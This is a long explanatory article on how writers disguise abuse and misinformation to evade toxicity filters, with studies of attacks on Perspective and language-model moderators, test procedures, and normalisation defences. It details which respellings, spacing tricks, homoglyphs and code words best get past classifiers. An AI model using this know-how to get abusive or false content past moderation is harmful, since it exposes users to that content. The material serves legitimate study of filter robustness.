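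This category includes emoji that stand for words, such as a picture of a brain for "brain", and code words that a group has agreed on, such as "teapot" in the table. Both words in "you teapot" are ordinary and correctly spelled, so neither a keyword filter nor a spelling corrector will catch the insult. A classifier will also miss it unless it has seen the code before or can infer the meaning from the conversation. Readers who lack the same clues will miss the meaning too, which is why Deutsche Welle avoids substitute words on TikTok.

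*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among fans of otome games (romantic story games aimed mainly at women), indicates that vocabulary is a more common disguise than character substitutions or emoji. On Weibo, nearly 40% of the abusive passages avoided plain wording in some way. Community slang and memes appeared in 26.49% of all abusive passages, substitutions by sound or appearance in 5.03%, and emoji in 1.79%. On these figures, undoing every homophone and lookalike would help a filter with about one abusive passage in twenty.

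Fans use slang with each other anyway, so the slang figure probably includes people who weren't trying to evade a filter, and the 40% may overstate deliberate evasion. A classifier that doesn't know a slang word can miss the abuse whatever the writer intended. The same study found that posts with this kind of abuse drew an average of 26.76 comments, against 8.37 for plainly worded abuse. The less plainly worded posts may be more provocative, or moderators may remove plain abuse before many people can reply.

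### The whole text

Most of the changes above leave some words intact, which helps a reader work out the altered ones. A cipher changes every word, so the reader loses that help. "Brx lglrw", for example, was written with a shift cipher. The reader must know the method and either have the patience to apply it or use a program that does. A language model can decode some ciphers by itself, usually with some loss of accuracy.

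Switching to another language is easier on readers who know that language. "Sinä hölmö" means "you fool" in Finnish, and a Finn reads it without effort. It gets past an English word list, and perhaps past a classifier trained on little Finnish. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues list translation among the tricks that Chinese internet users had already adopted against censorship, along with nicknames and splitting characters into their parts. But most people who write in Finnish do so because they speak it, so a filter that flags unfamiliar languages will mostly catch people who are hiding nothing.

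### The compromise between being understood and being detected

A writer who alters a text more heavily is more likely to get it past the filter but will lose more readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this compromise as a formula. Let d be the level of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the text, and D(d) the chance that the filter detects it. The text gets through with probability 1 − D(d), and a share U(d) of its readers then understand it. The writer therefore chooses the d that gives the highest value of

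U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

In this example with invented numbers, d is the number of altered words, and "Audience", the result of the formula, is the average share of readers who both receive and understand the message.

| Altered words | Readers who understand | Filter A detects | Audience with filter A | Filter B detects | Audience with filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
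| 1 | 95% | 70% | 28.5% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 30% | **56%** | 75% | 20% |
| 3 | 45% | 10% | 40.5% | 40% | **27%** |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 14.3% | 10% | 13.5% |

Against filter A, the writer does best by altering two words and reaches 56% of readers. Filter B is better at recognising light disguises, so the writer has to alter three words and reaches only 27%. At these levels of disguise, filter A misses 70% of messages and filter B misses 60%, so the miss rate improves only slightly even though the writer's audience halves. A filter can be useful by reducing how many readers disguised messages reach, even if it never catches the heaviest disguises.

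Fillies and colleagues expect U(d) to follow the S-shaped curve U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))), where β is the level at which half the readers understand and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. A group with a lot of shared background has a higher β. For example, friends who have said "teapot" for months can follow a message that would baffle a stranger.

They also expect the writer's best level to be usually just below the point where most readers stop understanding. That is true for filter A in the example. With filter B, the best level is past that point, because three altered words reach more people than two, even though they confuse over half of readers. The best level depends on both curves, so a filter's owner cannot find it from readers' understanding alone.

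The formula suits a spammer or propagandist who wants the largest possible audience and loses nothing else when a message fails. It suits some people in the previous section less well. A TikTok creator who might lose an account has reason to disguise words more heavily than the formula implies, and members of a closed community may be happy for outsiders not to understand.

### Testing the compromise on language models

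Fillies and colleagues tested their ideas on language models. They wrote 20 sentences containing common false claims about COVID-19, for example that masks starve the brain of oxygen. GPT-4o picked out the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its judgement that the claim was misinformation. A researcher then altered these words one at a time, starting with the most influential, to make five levels of disguise, from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence. Repeating this with seven strategies produced 700 items. The strategies were respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as a different real word, respelling it by sound, abbreviation, emoji, paraphrase and code words.

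The researchers tested seven language models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on these items. To measure detection, they asked each model whether each statement contained misinformation. To measure understanding, they asked it to reconstruct the altered words and accepted only answers at least 95% similar to the original.

Familiar respellings made little difference to detection. GPT-4o mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements when five words had been turned into non-words, mostly by well-known swaps such as "3" for "e". Spelling by sound, as in "Kovit" for "Covid", was also a weak disguise. For six of the seven models, the fitted curves for non-word respelling never reached the point where half the statements went undetected. In 2017, by contrast, one extra letter sharply lowered Perspective's score for an insult, although the two tests measured different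 things.

Altered characters still matter in some languages, such as Chinese. Chinese offers more ways to disguise a word because many characters consist of smaller parts. For example, 好 ("good") can become 女子, its two halves side by side. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 language models, some of which could also process images, on Chinese text with lookalike characters. Across 176,916 comparisons of plain and disguised text, the models consistently made worse moderation decisions when the text was disguised. Altering the key words did more harm than altering the words around them, and altering everything did the most. Lookalikes from other scripts were especially difficult for the models when they received them as text.

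Code words were the most effective disguise in Fillies and colleagues' experiment. With four in each sentence, 80% of the statements got past GPT-4o mini. Half got past with fewer than four, but the paper gives two figures for that threshold, 2.71 in its detailed results and 3.70 in its comparison of all seven models. The lower figure looks more typical, since the other six models have values between about 1.7 and 2.7.

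The same code words also often stopped the models from reconstructing the sentence. With one code word, GPT-4o mini recovered the original about 40% of the time, and with two, its fitted curve is close to zero. By the formula, code words are a poor choice because readers stop understanding the sentence before the filter stops catching it. This also casts doubt on the misses counted in the detection test, since a filter that lets a sentence through hasn't exposed anyone to misinformation if nobody can tell the sentence is about masks and oxygen.

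Real code words have readers who know them, but Fillies and colleagues tested no human readers and acknowledge that their results need such a test. Exact reconstruction is also a much stricter standard than understanding. The Weibo readers recovered every hidden keyword in under a third of readings but reported difficulty in fewer than 3%. If the researchers had scored only reconstruction, they would have concluded that homophones made most posts unreadable.

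The results for reconstruction are less reliable than those for detection. Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, but reconstruction did so in only 33. For GPT-4o, the fitted curve implies that reconstruction of non-word respellings drops to half after −0.95 altered words. A negative number of words is impossible, so the curve does not describe the data.

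The ranking of strategies is therefore more useful than the thresholds. To find out how many readers fail to understand a code word, researchers would have to show the same messages to people inside and outside the group that uses it, and ask them what each message means and which word it hides.

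## Measuring how much a toxicity classifier misses

Testers measure how much a disguise helps writers evade a classifier by comparing its results on the same texts before and after altering them. Most published tests skip a step, usually checking that people can still read the altered text or testing the classifier on harmless text.

### The procedure

1. Fix the threshold, then choose harmful texts that the filter catches in plain spelling.
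2. Alter them, one kind of disguise at a time. A single figure for a mixture of typos and missing spaces doesn't tell the filter's owner which one to repair.
3. Ask people what the altered texts mean, and drop the ones they misread.
4. Score the remaining texts and count the misses.
5. Alter harmless texts in the same way, and count how many the filter flags before and after.

The third step can remove many texts. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) took comments from a standard collection and replaced the most important word in each with a misspelling that somebody had used online. They paid five workers per sentence to compare it with the original. After excluding tasks in which workers couldn't point to the altered word, they had 1,707 sentences, and the workers accepted 1,339 of them (78.4%). The workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences whose key word had lost letters or contained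 special characters. Including the rejected sentences would exaggerate the attack success rate.

Altered sentences are easier to understand beside the originals, which real readers don't see. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) therefore never showed the same person both versions of a sentence. Their annotators judged 87.6% of the altered toxic sentences to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of the toxic sentences in plain spelling. Ordinary disagreement about what counts as toxic therefore explains most of the 12.4% of altered sentences that annotators did not judge toxic.

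The fifth step is needed because a classifier that flagged every odd spelling would do perfectly on the first four. Hosseini and colleagues noticed in 2017 that Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%. On a site that automatically accepts only comments below 30%, a harmless typo with that score would go to a moderator.

### A worked example

Suppose a filter flags 120 of 150 harmful comments, a recall of 80%. A tester then removes letters from the main insult in each of the 120. Readers can still understand 100 of the altered comments, and the filter misses 40 of those 100, so the attack success rate is 40%.

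If every harmful comment arrived in this disguise, recall would fall to

80% × (1 − 0.40) = 48%.

This assumes that the filter would still miss the 30 comments it missed in plain spelling if they were disguised, and that everyone who writes harmful comments uses the disguise. If only a quarter of the harmful comments were disguised, overall recall would be 72%.

The tester also removes letters from words in 500 harmless comments. The filter flags 15 of them before the change and 40 after it, so the false positive rate rises from 3% to 8%.

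A hundred comments is a small sample. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true attack success rate could plausibly be from 30% to 50%, and recall on disguised comments from 40% to 56%. If a second disguise got 50 out of another 100 comments past the filter, the tester could not be confident that it was better, because the margin on the 10-point difference is about 14 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many comments. Testing both disguises on the same comments and looking at the ones where the results differ also helps.

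### The noise floor

Some filters give different answers to the same text. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may flag a borderline comment on one run and pass it on the next. This biases the test, because the tester chose comments that the filter flagged the first time, and it flagged some of them only by chance.

Suppose the tester runs the 100 plain comments again, unchanged, and the filter misses 6. The noise floor is then an "attack success rate" of 6%. A disguise that gets 8% of comments through may have no effect, but most of a 40% rate must come from the disguise. The tester should therefore score the plain texts as many times as the altered ones and report both results. Using only comments that the filter flags five times out of five would lower the floor, but would also leave out the borderline comments, which a light disguise is most likely to get through.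 The same precaution applies to tests of safeguard classifiers on encoded requests if the judge is a language model.

A classifier with stable scores can cause a similar problem if its developer retrains it halfway through the test. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, did not publish a log of changes to the model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) cites an earlier rescoring of *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of texts for testing language models. A later version of Perspective relabelled about 10,000 unchanged prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number labelled toxic. If a tester had scored plain texts with the old version and disguised ones with the new, much of the apparent evasion would have come from the retraining. Scoring the plain and disguised texts on the same day reduces this risk.

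### Nine sentences in 2017

Jigsaw opened a demonstration website for Perspective on February 23, 2017. Four days later, according to a University of Washington news release, engineers at the university posted a paper on how to deceive it. Hosseini and colleagues had taken nine of the website's own example sentences and altered the insults by hand, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a dot inside a word or spacing its letters out. The plain sentences scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. The score of the "idiiot" comment fell from 84% to 20%. The largest fall, from 86% to 2%, came from writing "st.upid".

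At any threshold from 21% to 79%, the attack would succeed on all nine sentences. This doesn't predict how often an ordinary misspelling would work, because the attack involved trying different changes until the score dropped. The paper describes Perspective as somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words. The nine sentences showed that effective respellings existed and that a writer could find them without access to the model. A respelling that worked in one sentence also tended to work in others, so writers could have compiled a dictionary of them.

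The engineers also tested for false alarms by adding "not" to the same sentences, as in "you're not an idiot". The scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective's scores seemed to depend more on the insult than on the meaning of the sentence, which would also explain why altering that one word lowered them so much.

### Seven detectors in 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues automatically altered whole test sets instead of using hand-picked examples. They rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from earlier research, two based on short runs of characters and five based on whole words. They reported F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are hateful. An F1 of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the detector caught no hateful items. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in each group.

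| Change to the hateful texts | Character-based detectors | Word-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Two inner letters swapped | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Leetspeak | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Space added inside words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| 10 to 50 common words added at the end | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |

Removing the spaces made the word-based detectors useless. Each comment became a single unknown word, so their decisions depended on how they had learned to treat unknown words. One of the seven associated unknown words with harmless text. That detector had seemed unusually good at not flagging offensive but non-hateful comments, until the researchers found that over 40% of the words in those comments were missing from its vocabulary.

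The researchers then combined two of the changes by removing the spaces and adding the word "love". *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, an article by the Finnish research institute HIIT, gives the example of "I hate you" becoming "Ihateyou love". The only word a word-based detector can recognise there is "love". All five word-based detectors scored 0.01 or less, while the character-based detectors kept scores of 0.52 and 0.55.

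The test has two gaps. The researchers relied on earlier reading research and their own judgment for the claim that people could understand the altered texts. They also altered only the hateful texts, so the F1 scores don't include false alarms on harmless comments with typos or missing spaces.

### Perspective after the first fixes

Gröndahl and colleagues also rescored the nine respelled sentences from 2017 with Perspective, and most scored much higher than before. Ye and colleagues rescored two of them in 2022.

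| Respelling in the sentence | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 20% | 94% | 88% |
| mo.ron | 13% | 64% | 86% |
| st.upid ("…it's getting warmer") | 2% | 38% | not tested |

Scores for the plain sentences had also changed. The score for the one with "moron" rose from 80% to 96% between 2017 and 2018, so part of the improvement may be a general rise in scores.

How well Perspective had recovered by 2018 depends on the threshold. All nine plain sentences scored at least 88%. At a threshold of 50%, Perspective would have missed one of the nine respelled versions, an attack success rate of 11%. At 80%, it would have missed six, or 67%. Studies of Perspective have used thresholds of 40%, 50%, 66% and 70%, which is one reason their headline figures are not directly comparable.

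When the researchers removed the spaces from the same nine sentences and added "love", every score fell below 40%, which was Perspective's upper limit at the time for "unlikely to be considered toxic".

*All You Need is "Leet"* found much the same pattern on a larger scale. The paper is dated 2025, but its tests probably date from 2019, because it refers to events of 2018 as happening "last year". The two researchers report that the 2017 respellings by then received high scores. They then altered 20,705 tweets in seven ways. For the changes aimed at particular words, they found the most toxic word in a tweet by deleting each word in turn and seeing how far the score fell.

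| Alteration | Tweets that left the "toxic" category |
|---|---|
| Letters swapped in up to two words | 31.2% |
| Invisible characters in a word | 46.9% |
| Homoglyphs in three words | 57.2% |
| Spaces turned into underscores | 78.5% |
| Spaces removed | 79.8% |

The swapped letters, which most resemble the 2017 respellings, did least. Changes to the spacing did most, as they had against the word-based detectors.

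The paper's best attack, which combined underscores with homoglyphs, evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful text. This figure includes tweets that Perspective didn't score because it didn't recognise the language. Without them, the figure is 79.8%. A site could hold unscored comments for review instead of publishing them. The researchers also counted a tweet as evading detection if its score fell from just above 66% to just below, into a middle band labelled "maybe toxic". But they divided by all the tweets, not just those initially rated toxic, so the percentages are lower than the attack success rate would be. They checked whether the meaning survived only by showing some examples to classmates, who unanimously agreed that these were still hateful.

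Fixing published examples is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will catch the next disguise. Gil and colleagues confirmed this with a program that had learned to alter toxic comments, replacing an average of five characters in each. Its changes lowered Perspective's score to 70% or less, out of the toxic range, for 42% of 136 toxic comments. In another of their examples, changing one letter of a swear word cut the score from 79% to 7%. Ye and colleagues reported that the same altered comment scored 55% by 2022, which was an improvement but still below the original score.

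Outsiders couldn't tell whether Jigsaw had trained the model on the published respellings or improved its handling of misspelled words in general. A classifier's owner can find out by keeping the old examples, to check that earlier fixes still work, and by adding new alterations to each test that the developers haven't seen. If the classifier catches the old examples but misses the new ones, the fix didn't extend to misspellings in general.

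Jigsaw later made a broader change, building a model that reads bytes instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary, partly to cope with misspellings and other disguises. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. They report better results against such disguises but say the work is ongoing.

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking new requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the tests described here on the service itself. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it, but those scores cannot show how it would have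 scored text with a new disguise.

### Alterations by machines and by people

Most of these tests used changes that researchers or their programs had invented. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked whether people really write that way by searching real comments for respellings produced by three rule-based programs. One program, TextBugger, imitates typing errors. Of its respellings of five common swear words, 51.6% had each been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters. Of its respellings of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% appeared in 34 million comments on news articles. The other two programs use accented letters and lookalike characters, and no more than 3.2% of their respellings appeared in either set of comments.

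The researchers then collected respellings written by people. They gathered 18 million sentences from sources likely to contain offensive language and gave every word a code for roughly how it sounds, treating a zero as an "o", for example. They counted words with the same code and nearly the same letters as versions of each other, such as "dirrrty" and "dirty", and found more than 600,000 respellings. Of those for the same offensive words, 82.4% met the Reddit test and 55.7% appeared in the news comments. High figures are expected for spellings taken from online writing, but these do show that people reuse such spellings.

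Readers shown pairs of altered sentences also more often chose the ones with human respellings as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. For "dumb", the collection included "dummb", while TextBugger produced "dub", which is a different word.

A test with unrealistic spellings can end up measuring a technical detail. The program that adds accents fooled one of the researchers' detectors at least 99% of the time, but it fooled another, which strips accents before processing text, at most 13% of the time. The second detector's owner would learn almost nothing from that result about how the detector handles misspellings like "dummb".

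The way testers choose among realistic spellings matters even more. Le and colleagues gave Perspective 200 toxic comments and measured the share it recognised. They call this "precision", but it amounts to recall because all the comments were toxic. Perspective recognised 95% in plain spelling. When the researchers replaced words at random with human respellings, it recognised 90% with a quarter of each sentence altered and 82% with half altered. They then ran a search that tried human and TextBugger spellings for each important word and kept whichever lowered the score most, and recognition fell to 12%. The attack success rate was therefore roughly 14% for random respellings of half the sentence and 87% for the search.

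The first figure is closer to how a filter would perform against people who respell words out of habit, and the second to how it would perform against a determined writer who has unlimited tries and can see the score. Real users are mostly somewhere in between. Roblox players, for example, can see which words the filter masked, but not a score showing how close they came to getting past it.

*HateCheck* takes a different approach. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test cases, each aimed at one ability, such as recognising a threat or leaving a harmless use of a swear word alone. Five annotators checked every case they drafted. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of them, and the researchers dropped the rest. Five of the 29 tests cover spelling. In December 2020, Perspective's results on these were:

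| Spelling test | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 88.7% |
| Missing word boundaries | 80.1% |
| Missing letters | 74.3% |
| Spaces between letters | 74.0% |
| Leetspeak | 68.2% |

Perspective flagged 98.6% of plain statements of hatred, so all five changes seem to have lowered its detection rate, and the owner of a similar filter could use these results to decide which change to address first. The lowest figure, for leetspeak, is based on 173 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The real margin is probably larger, because many cases are the same sentence with a different group named.

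*HateCheck* doesn't first select cases that the filter catches in plain spelling, so these percentages are not attack success rates. For example, another commercial filter, SiftNinja, caught 22.5% of the hateful sentences with spaces between the letters but only 7.9% of the plain statements of hatred, so its poor results were not due to the spelling.

All five spelling tests contain only hateful text, so a filter that flagged every misspelling would score 100%. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), ChatGPT scored between 83.5% and 100%, depending on the language, on the tests for missing word boundaries, added spaces and leetspeak. But it correctly passed at most 41% of harmless comments that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and only 1.4% in one language. A model that flags this readily will do well on any test that contains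 only hateful text. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness.

Respellings collected from people are the better guide to how a filter will fail in everyday use, provided that the tester samples them about as often as people use them. *HateCheck* is better for finding which kind of spelling causes the failures, and a search for the most damaging respelling gives an idea of the worst case. This ranking is based on how realistic the spellings are. None of these studies compared its results with the comments that a live filter later missed.

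Le and colleagues grouped words by sound, so their large collection of human respellings would not link "unalive" to "kill", or "teapot" to "idiot". A filter could therefore do well on every test in this section and still miss much of the abuse on a site where slang is the most common disguise, as it was on Weibo. The best source of test items is probably the site itself, starting with recent comments that the filter let through and users reported.

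## Making a classifier read altered spellings

The owner of a filter can improve how it handles altered spellings in two ways. The first is normalisation, which rewrites the text before the filter checks it, for example by changing "id10t" to "idiot". This works for both keyword filters and toxicity classifiers. The second is to change the classifier, either by training it on altered spellings or by choosing a design that copes better with them. Normalisation suits disguises that a simple rule can reverse, such as invisible characters, while training suits those that follow no simple rule, such as missing letters.

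### Rewriting an insult step by step

Suppose somebody writes "you idiot" with several disguises at once. The Cyrillic letter "і" replaces the first "i", and an invisible character follows the "d". The digits 1 and 0 replace the second "i" and the "o". The "t" is a fullwidth letter, a wide form meant for use among Chinese or Japanese characters. Spaces separate the letters. A raised dot marks the invisible character in this table.

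| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Disguised text | you і d· 1 0 ｔ |
| 1. Remove invisible characters | you і d 1 0 ｔ |
| 2. Replace homoglyphs | you i d 1 0 ｔ |
| 3. Apply Unicode compatibility normalisation | you i d 1 0 t |
| 4. Rejoin spaced letters | you id10t |
| 5. Turn digits back into letters | you idiot |

The second step changes nothing a reader would notice, but the first letter of the insult now has the code of a Latin "i".

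The order of the steps matters. The invisible character has to be removed before step 4, which looks for single characters separated by spaces, because "d·" would count as two characters and interrupt the run. Step 5 should change digits only in strings that also contain letters, or it would garble every number in the text. It therefore has to follow step 4, because the "1" and "0" look like ordinary numbers until step 4 joins them to the letters.

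Step 4 can also join separate words. It turns "You are a f o o l" into "You are afool", because the article "a" is a single letter. A whole-word entry for "fool" then does not match.

Step 3 uses a procedure from Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code. Di Cristofaro explains that Unicode recognises two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different codes for the same visible character, such as "é" stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers different styles of the same character, such as "①" and "1". Compatibility normalisation replaces styled characters, including fullwidth and ornamental letters, with ordinary ones.

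Standard Unicode normalisation does not change the Cyrillic "і", because Unicode treats it as a letter of another alphabet, not a style of the Latin "i". Unicode lists such lookalikes separately, as "confusables". A filter that applies only normalisation leaves every Cyrillic homoglyph in place, so it also needs a table of lookalikes.

### Choosing among possible readings

The last step in the table was simpler than usual. In "id10t", the 1 could stand for "i", "l" or the number one, and the 0 for "o" or zero, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 readings. Only one of them, "idiot", is an English word. Each ambiguous character multiplies the number of readings, so a string with ten such characters and three options for each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 readings.

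Some filters avoid ambiguity by giving each symbol only one meaning. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxicity in game chat, always turns 1 into "i", 5 into "s" and 7 into "t". This is fast, but it turns "1oser" into "ioser" instead of "loser". Repeated letters are ambiguous too. A program must shorten the run of o's in "fooool" to two, but the run of i's in "idiiiot" to one.

A dictionary can settle most of these cases. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, Lee and Ng (2005) used one with 45,475 words to decode spam. They assumed that a spammer starts with a real word and, at each letter, may write it correctly, write a substitute, add an extra character or leave the letter out. Their program finds the sequence of words and changes most likely to have produced the text. It can read "mortg3ge" as "mortgage" because "mortgege" and "mortgige" are not words.

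For a single word, the program in effect chooses the word w that gives the highest value of

P(w) × P(s | w),

where P(w) is how common the word is, and P(s | w) is the chance that somebody disguising it would write the string s. Suppose the string is "3at", and writers sometimes use 3 for "b" as well as "e". If "eat" is four times as common as "bat", and 3 stands for "e" ten times as often as for "b", then "eat" wins by 40 to 1. That is the wrong answer in "you old 3at".

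A language model can improve on this because it also uses the neighbouring words. If "bat" is 500 times as likely as "eat" after "you old", that ratio replaces the fourfold difference in how common the words are. The tenfold preference for "e" still counts against "bat", so "bat" is now 500 ÷ 10, or 50, times as likely as "eat" overall.

Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of hand-corrected spam for estimating how often each symbol replaces each letter, and most symbol-letter pairs never appeared in those lines. The program therefore estimated these frequencies from general features, such as whether two characters look or sound alike. This let it recognise "<" as a "c" without having seen an example.

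The program recovered 796 of 849 disguised words (93.8%) in another 606 lines of spam. It did best on extra characters (96%) and worst on substituted ones (90.9%). Most of its success came from simple features, since a version that used only whether two characters were identical and what kinds of extra character spammers insert still recovered 93.1%.

The dictionary also caused errors, because the program replaced unfamiliar words with familiar ones. It read "corvette" as "corbett", "panasonic" as "pan sonic" and "dieting" as "editing". Lee and Ng then let the program accept unknown words if their letters followed each other in a plausible order. Accuracy on all words rose from 94.5% to 95.6%, but accuracy on disguised words fell to 92.0% because the program sometimes accepted a disguised spelling as a new word.

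They also tested whether a filter could detect disguised text without decoding it. A simple classifier based on features such as odd characters and unknown words was right only 70% of the time on single lines, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary e-mail is full of typing errors, web addresses and emoticons, which look much like disguises.

The program's main drawback was speed. It processed 240 characters a second, so an e-mail of 2,400 characters took ten seconds. A slide presentation on the website of Virus Bulletin, a computer security publication, described it as accurate but too slow for company mail filters. Lee, Jeong and Choi later simplified the method in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* by merging many of the model's internal states.

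Another way to save time is to search only for words relevant to the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, did this for Perspective after the 2017 attack on it. Their program searched for approximate matches to a short list of toxic terms, allowing for lookalike symbols, repeated letters and stray punctuation. It replaced each match with the plain word and sent the result to Perspective.

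They tested the repair on 24 toxic comments, making 1,000 lightly disguised and 1,000 heavily disguised versions of each. Without the repair, Perspective's average score fell below 50% for 18 of the comments when lightly disguised and 22 when heavily disguised. With it, the average returned to within three percentage points of the original score for 21 comments when lightly disguised and 20 when heavily disguised. The largest remaining drop was 26 points. Processing took about twice as long with the repair.

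These results are probably better than a live filter would achieve, because the list of toxic terms came from the 24 test comments and the disguises were kinds the program was built to reverse. The program did not handle swapped letters or letters built from two symbols. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano did not measure how often it found insults in harmless comments, the main risk of searching only for bad words.

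### How much rewriting recovers

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a classifier that labels Polish text as hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm, and can apply more than one label. They altered 520 harmful requests in six ways, then ran the classifier on them with and without a program that first tried to restore the normal spelling. The program replaced homoglyphs, rejoined spaced letters, shortened repeated letters and reversed leetspeak, but left web addresses, e-mail addresses and numbers unchanged.

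Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, with each category weighted equally however many texts it contained. They also measured changed predictions, the share of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions that differed from its decisions on the unaltered text.

| Alteration | Macro F1 without rewriting | With rewriting | Changed predictions without rewriting | With rewriting |
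|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The classifier scored 0.496 on unaltered text. The alterations lowered its score to an average of 0.405, and rewriting recovered 0.069 of the roughly 0.09 lost. For each alteration, the classifier makes 2,600 decisions, one for each of five categories on each of 520 requests. The alterations changed an average of about 226 of these decisions, and rewriting reduced that to about 80.

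Rewriting therefore brought the classifier nearly back to its performance on plain text, which was modest. It cannot make a classifier better than it is on plain text. The macro F1 figures, though given to three decimal places, are also imprecise, because nearly all the requests concern crime, and Górski and colleagues warn that vulgarity has only four examples in their test split.

They also call the test a "partly closed loop". Their training data already included homoglyphs, leetspeak and missing accents, three of the six alterations, and they wrote the rewriting program to reverse changes they had made themselves. New disguises would probably work better than the ones tested. Since all 520 requests were harmful, the test also couldn't measure false alarms.

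The same altered characters that disrupt toxicity classifiers also disrupt AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both human and machine texts, then cleaned them by deleting invisible characters, replacing homoglyphs and applying compatibility normalisation.

Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters exactly. The other 3% differed only because compatibility normalisation also changed characters that were in the original. Cleaning restored only 31% of the texts with homoglyphs exactly, mainly because the table of lookalikes lacked a Cyrillic version of the capital "I". But most of these texts were very close to the originals, and the detectors recovered most of their accuracy on them.

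The study also shows that disguises can cause false alarms. Invisible characters made one detector label 98.5% of human-written texts as machine-written, and cleaning the text reduced that to 1.0%. A toxicity classifier could similarly flag harmless text copied from a web page that contains such characters.

A longer table of lookalikes did not help. Shill and Nandi's own table had 47 entries, and the full Unicode list has 1,861 that map to ordinary letters, digits or symbols. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table. But it changed 15% of unaltered texts, compared with 3%, and raised the number of false accusations for four of the nine detectors. The full list maps several characters to the same letter, so a lookalike of a capital "I" can become a lowercase "l". Shill and Nandi recommend matching the table to the disguises a filter's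 owner expects.

### What rewriting damages

A table of homoglyphs meant for English does its most serious damage to text in other languages. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") is spelled with three letters that look Latin, so the table turns it into the English "cop". More often, the table changes only part of a word. It replaces the middle letter of the Russian "нет" ("no") with a Latin "e", and the second letter of the Greek "το" ("the") with a Latin "o". The results look normal but no longer match a Russian or Greek word list, and a classifier will split them into unfamiliar tokens.

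A safer rule is to replace homoglyphs only in words that mix alphabets, since ordinary Russian words do not. A writer can get around this rule by using lookalikes for the whole word, such as Cyrillic "сор" for "cop". The program can then check the rest of the sentence, because a Cyrillic word is more suspicious in an English comment than in a Russian one.

Removing accents causes a similar loss. In Polish, it turns "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard). Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accents, because the process loses information and their classifier already performed well without them. Yorùbá, a West African language, uses accents to mark tone, so "ọkọ̀" (vehicle) and "ọkọ́" (hoe) look the same without them. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) nevertheless removed them so that its program would treat marked and unmarked spellings alike. This is reasonable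 where many people type without the marks, but the program then has to distinguish the words by context.

Programs that undo altered spellings can also damage numbers. Lee and Ng's program deleted an interest rate of "3.50%" from a mortgage advertisement, though the rate might have helped to identify the message as spam. Compatibility normalisation turns 2⁵ into 25. Product codes are harder to protect than plain numbers because they mix letters and digits, as leetspeak does. A program that turns every 5 into an "s" will change the name of the Samsung Galaxy A55 phone from "A55" to "ass". An exception list can protect known codes, but it will need updating as new products appear.

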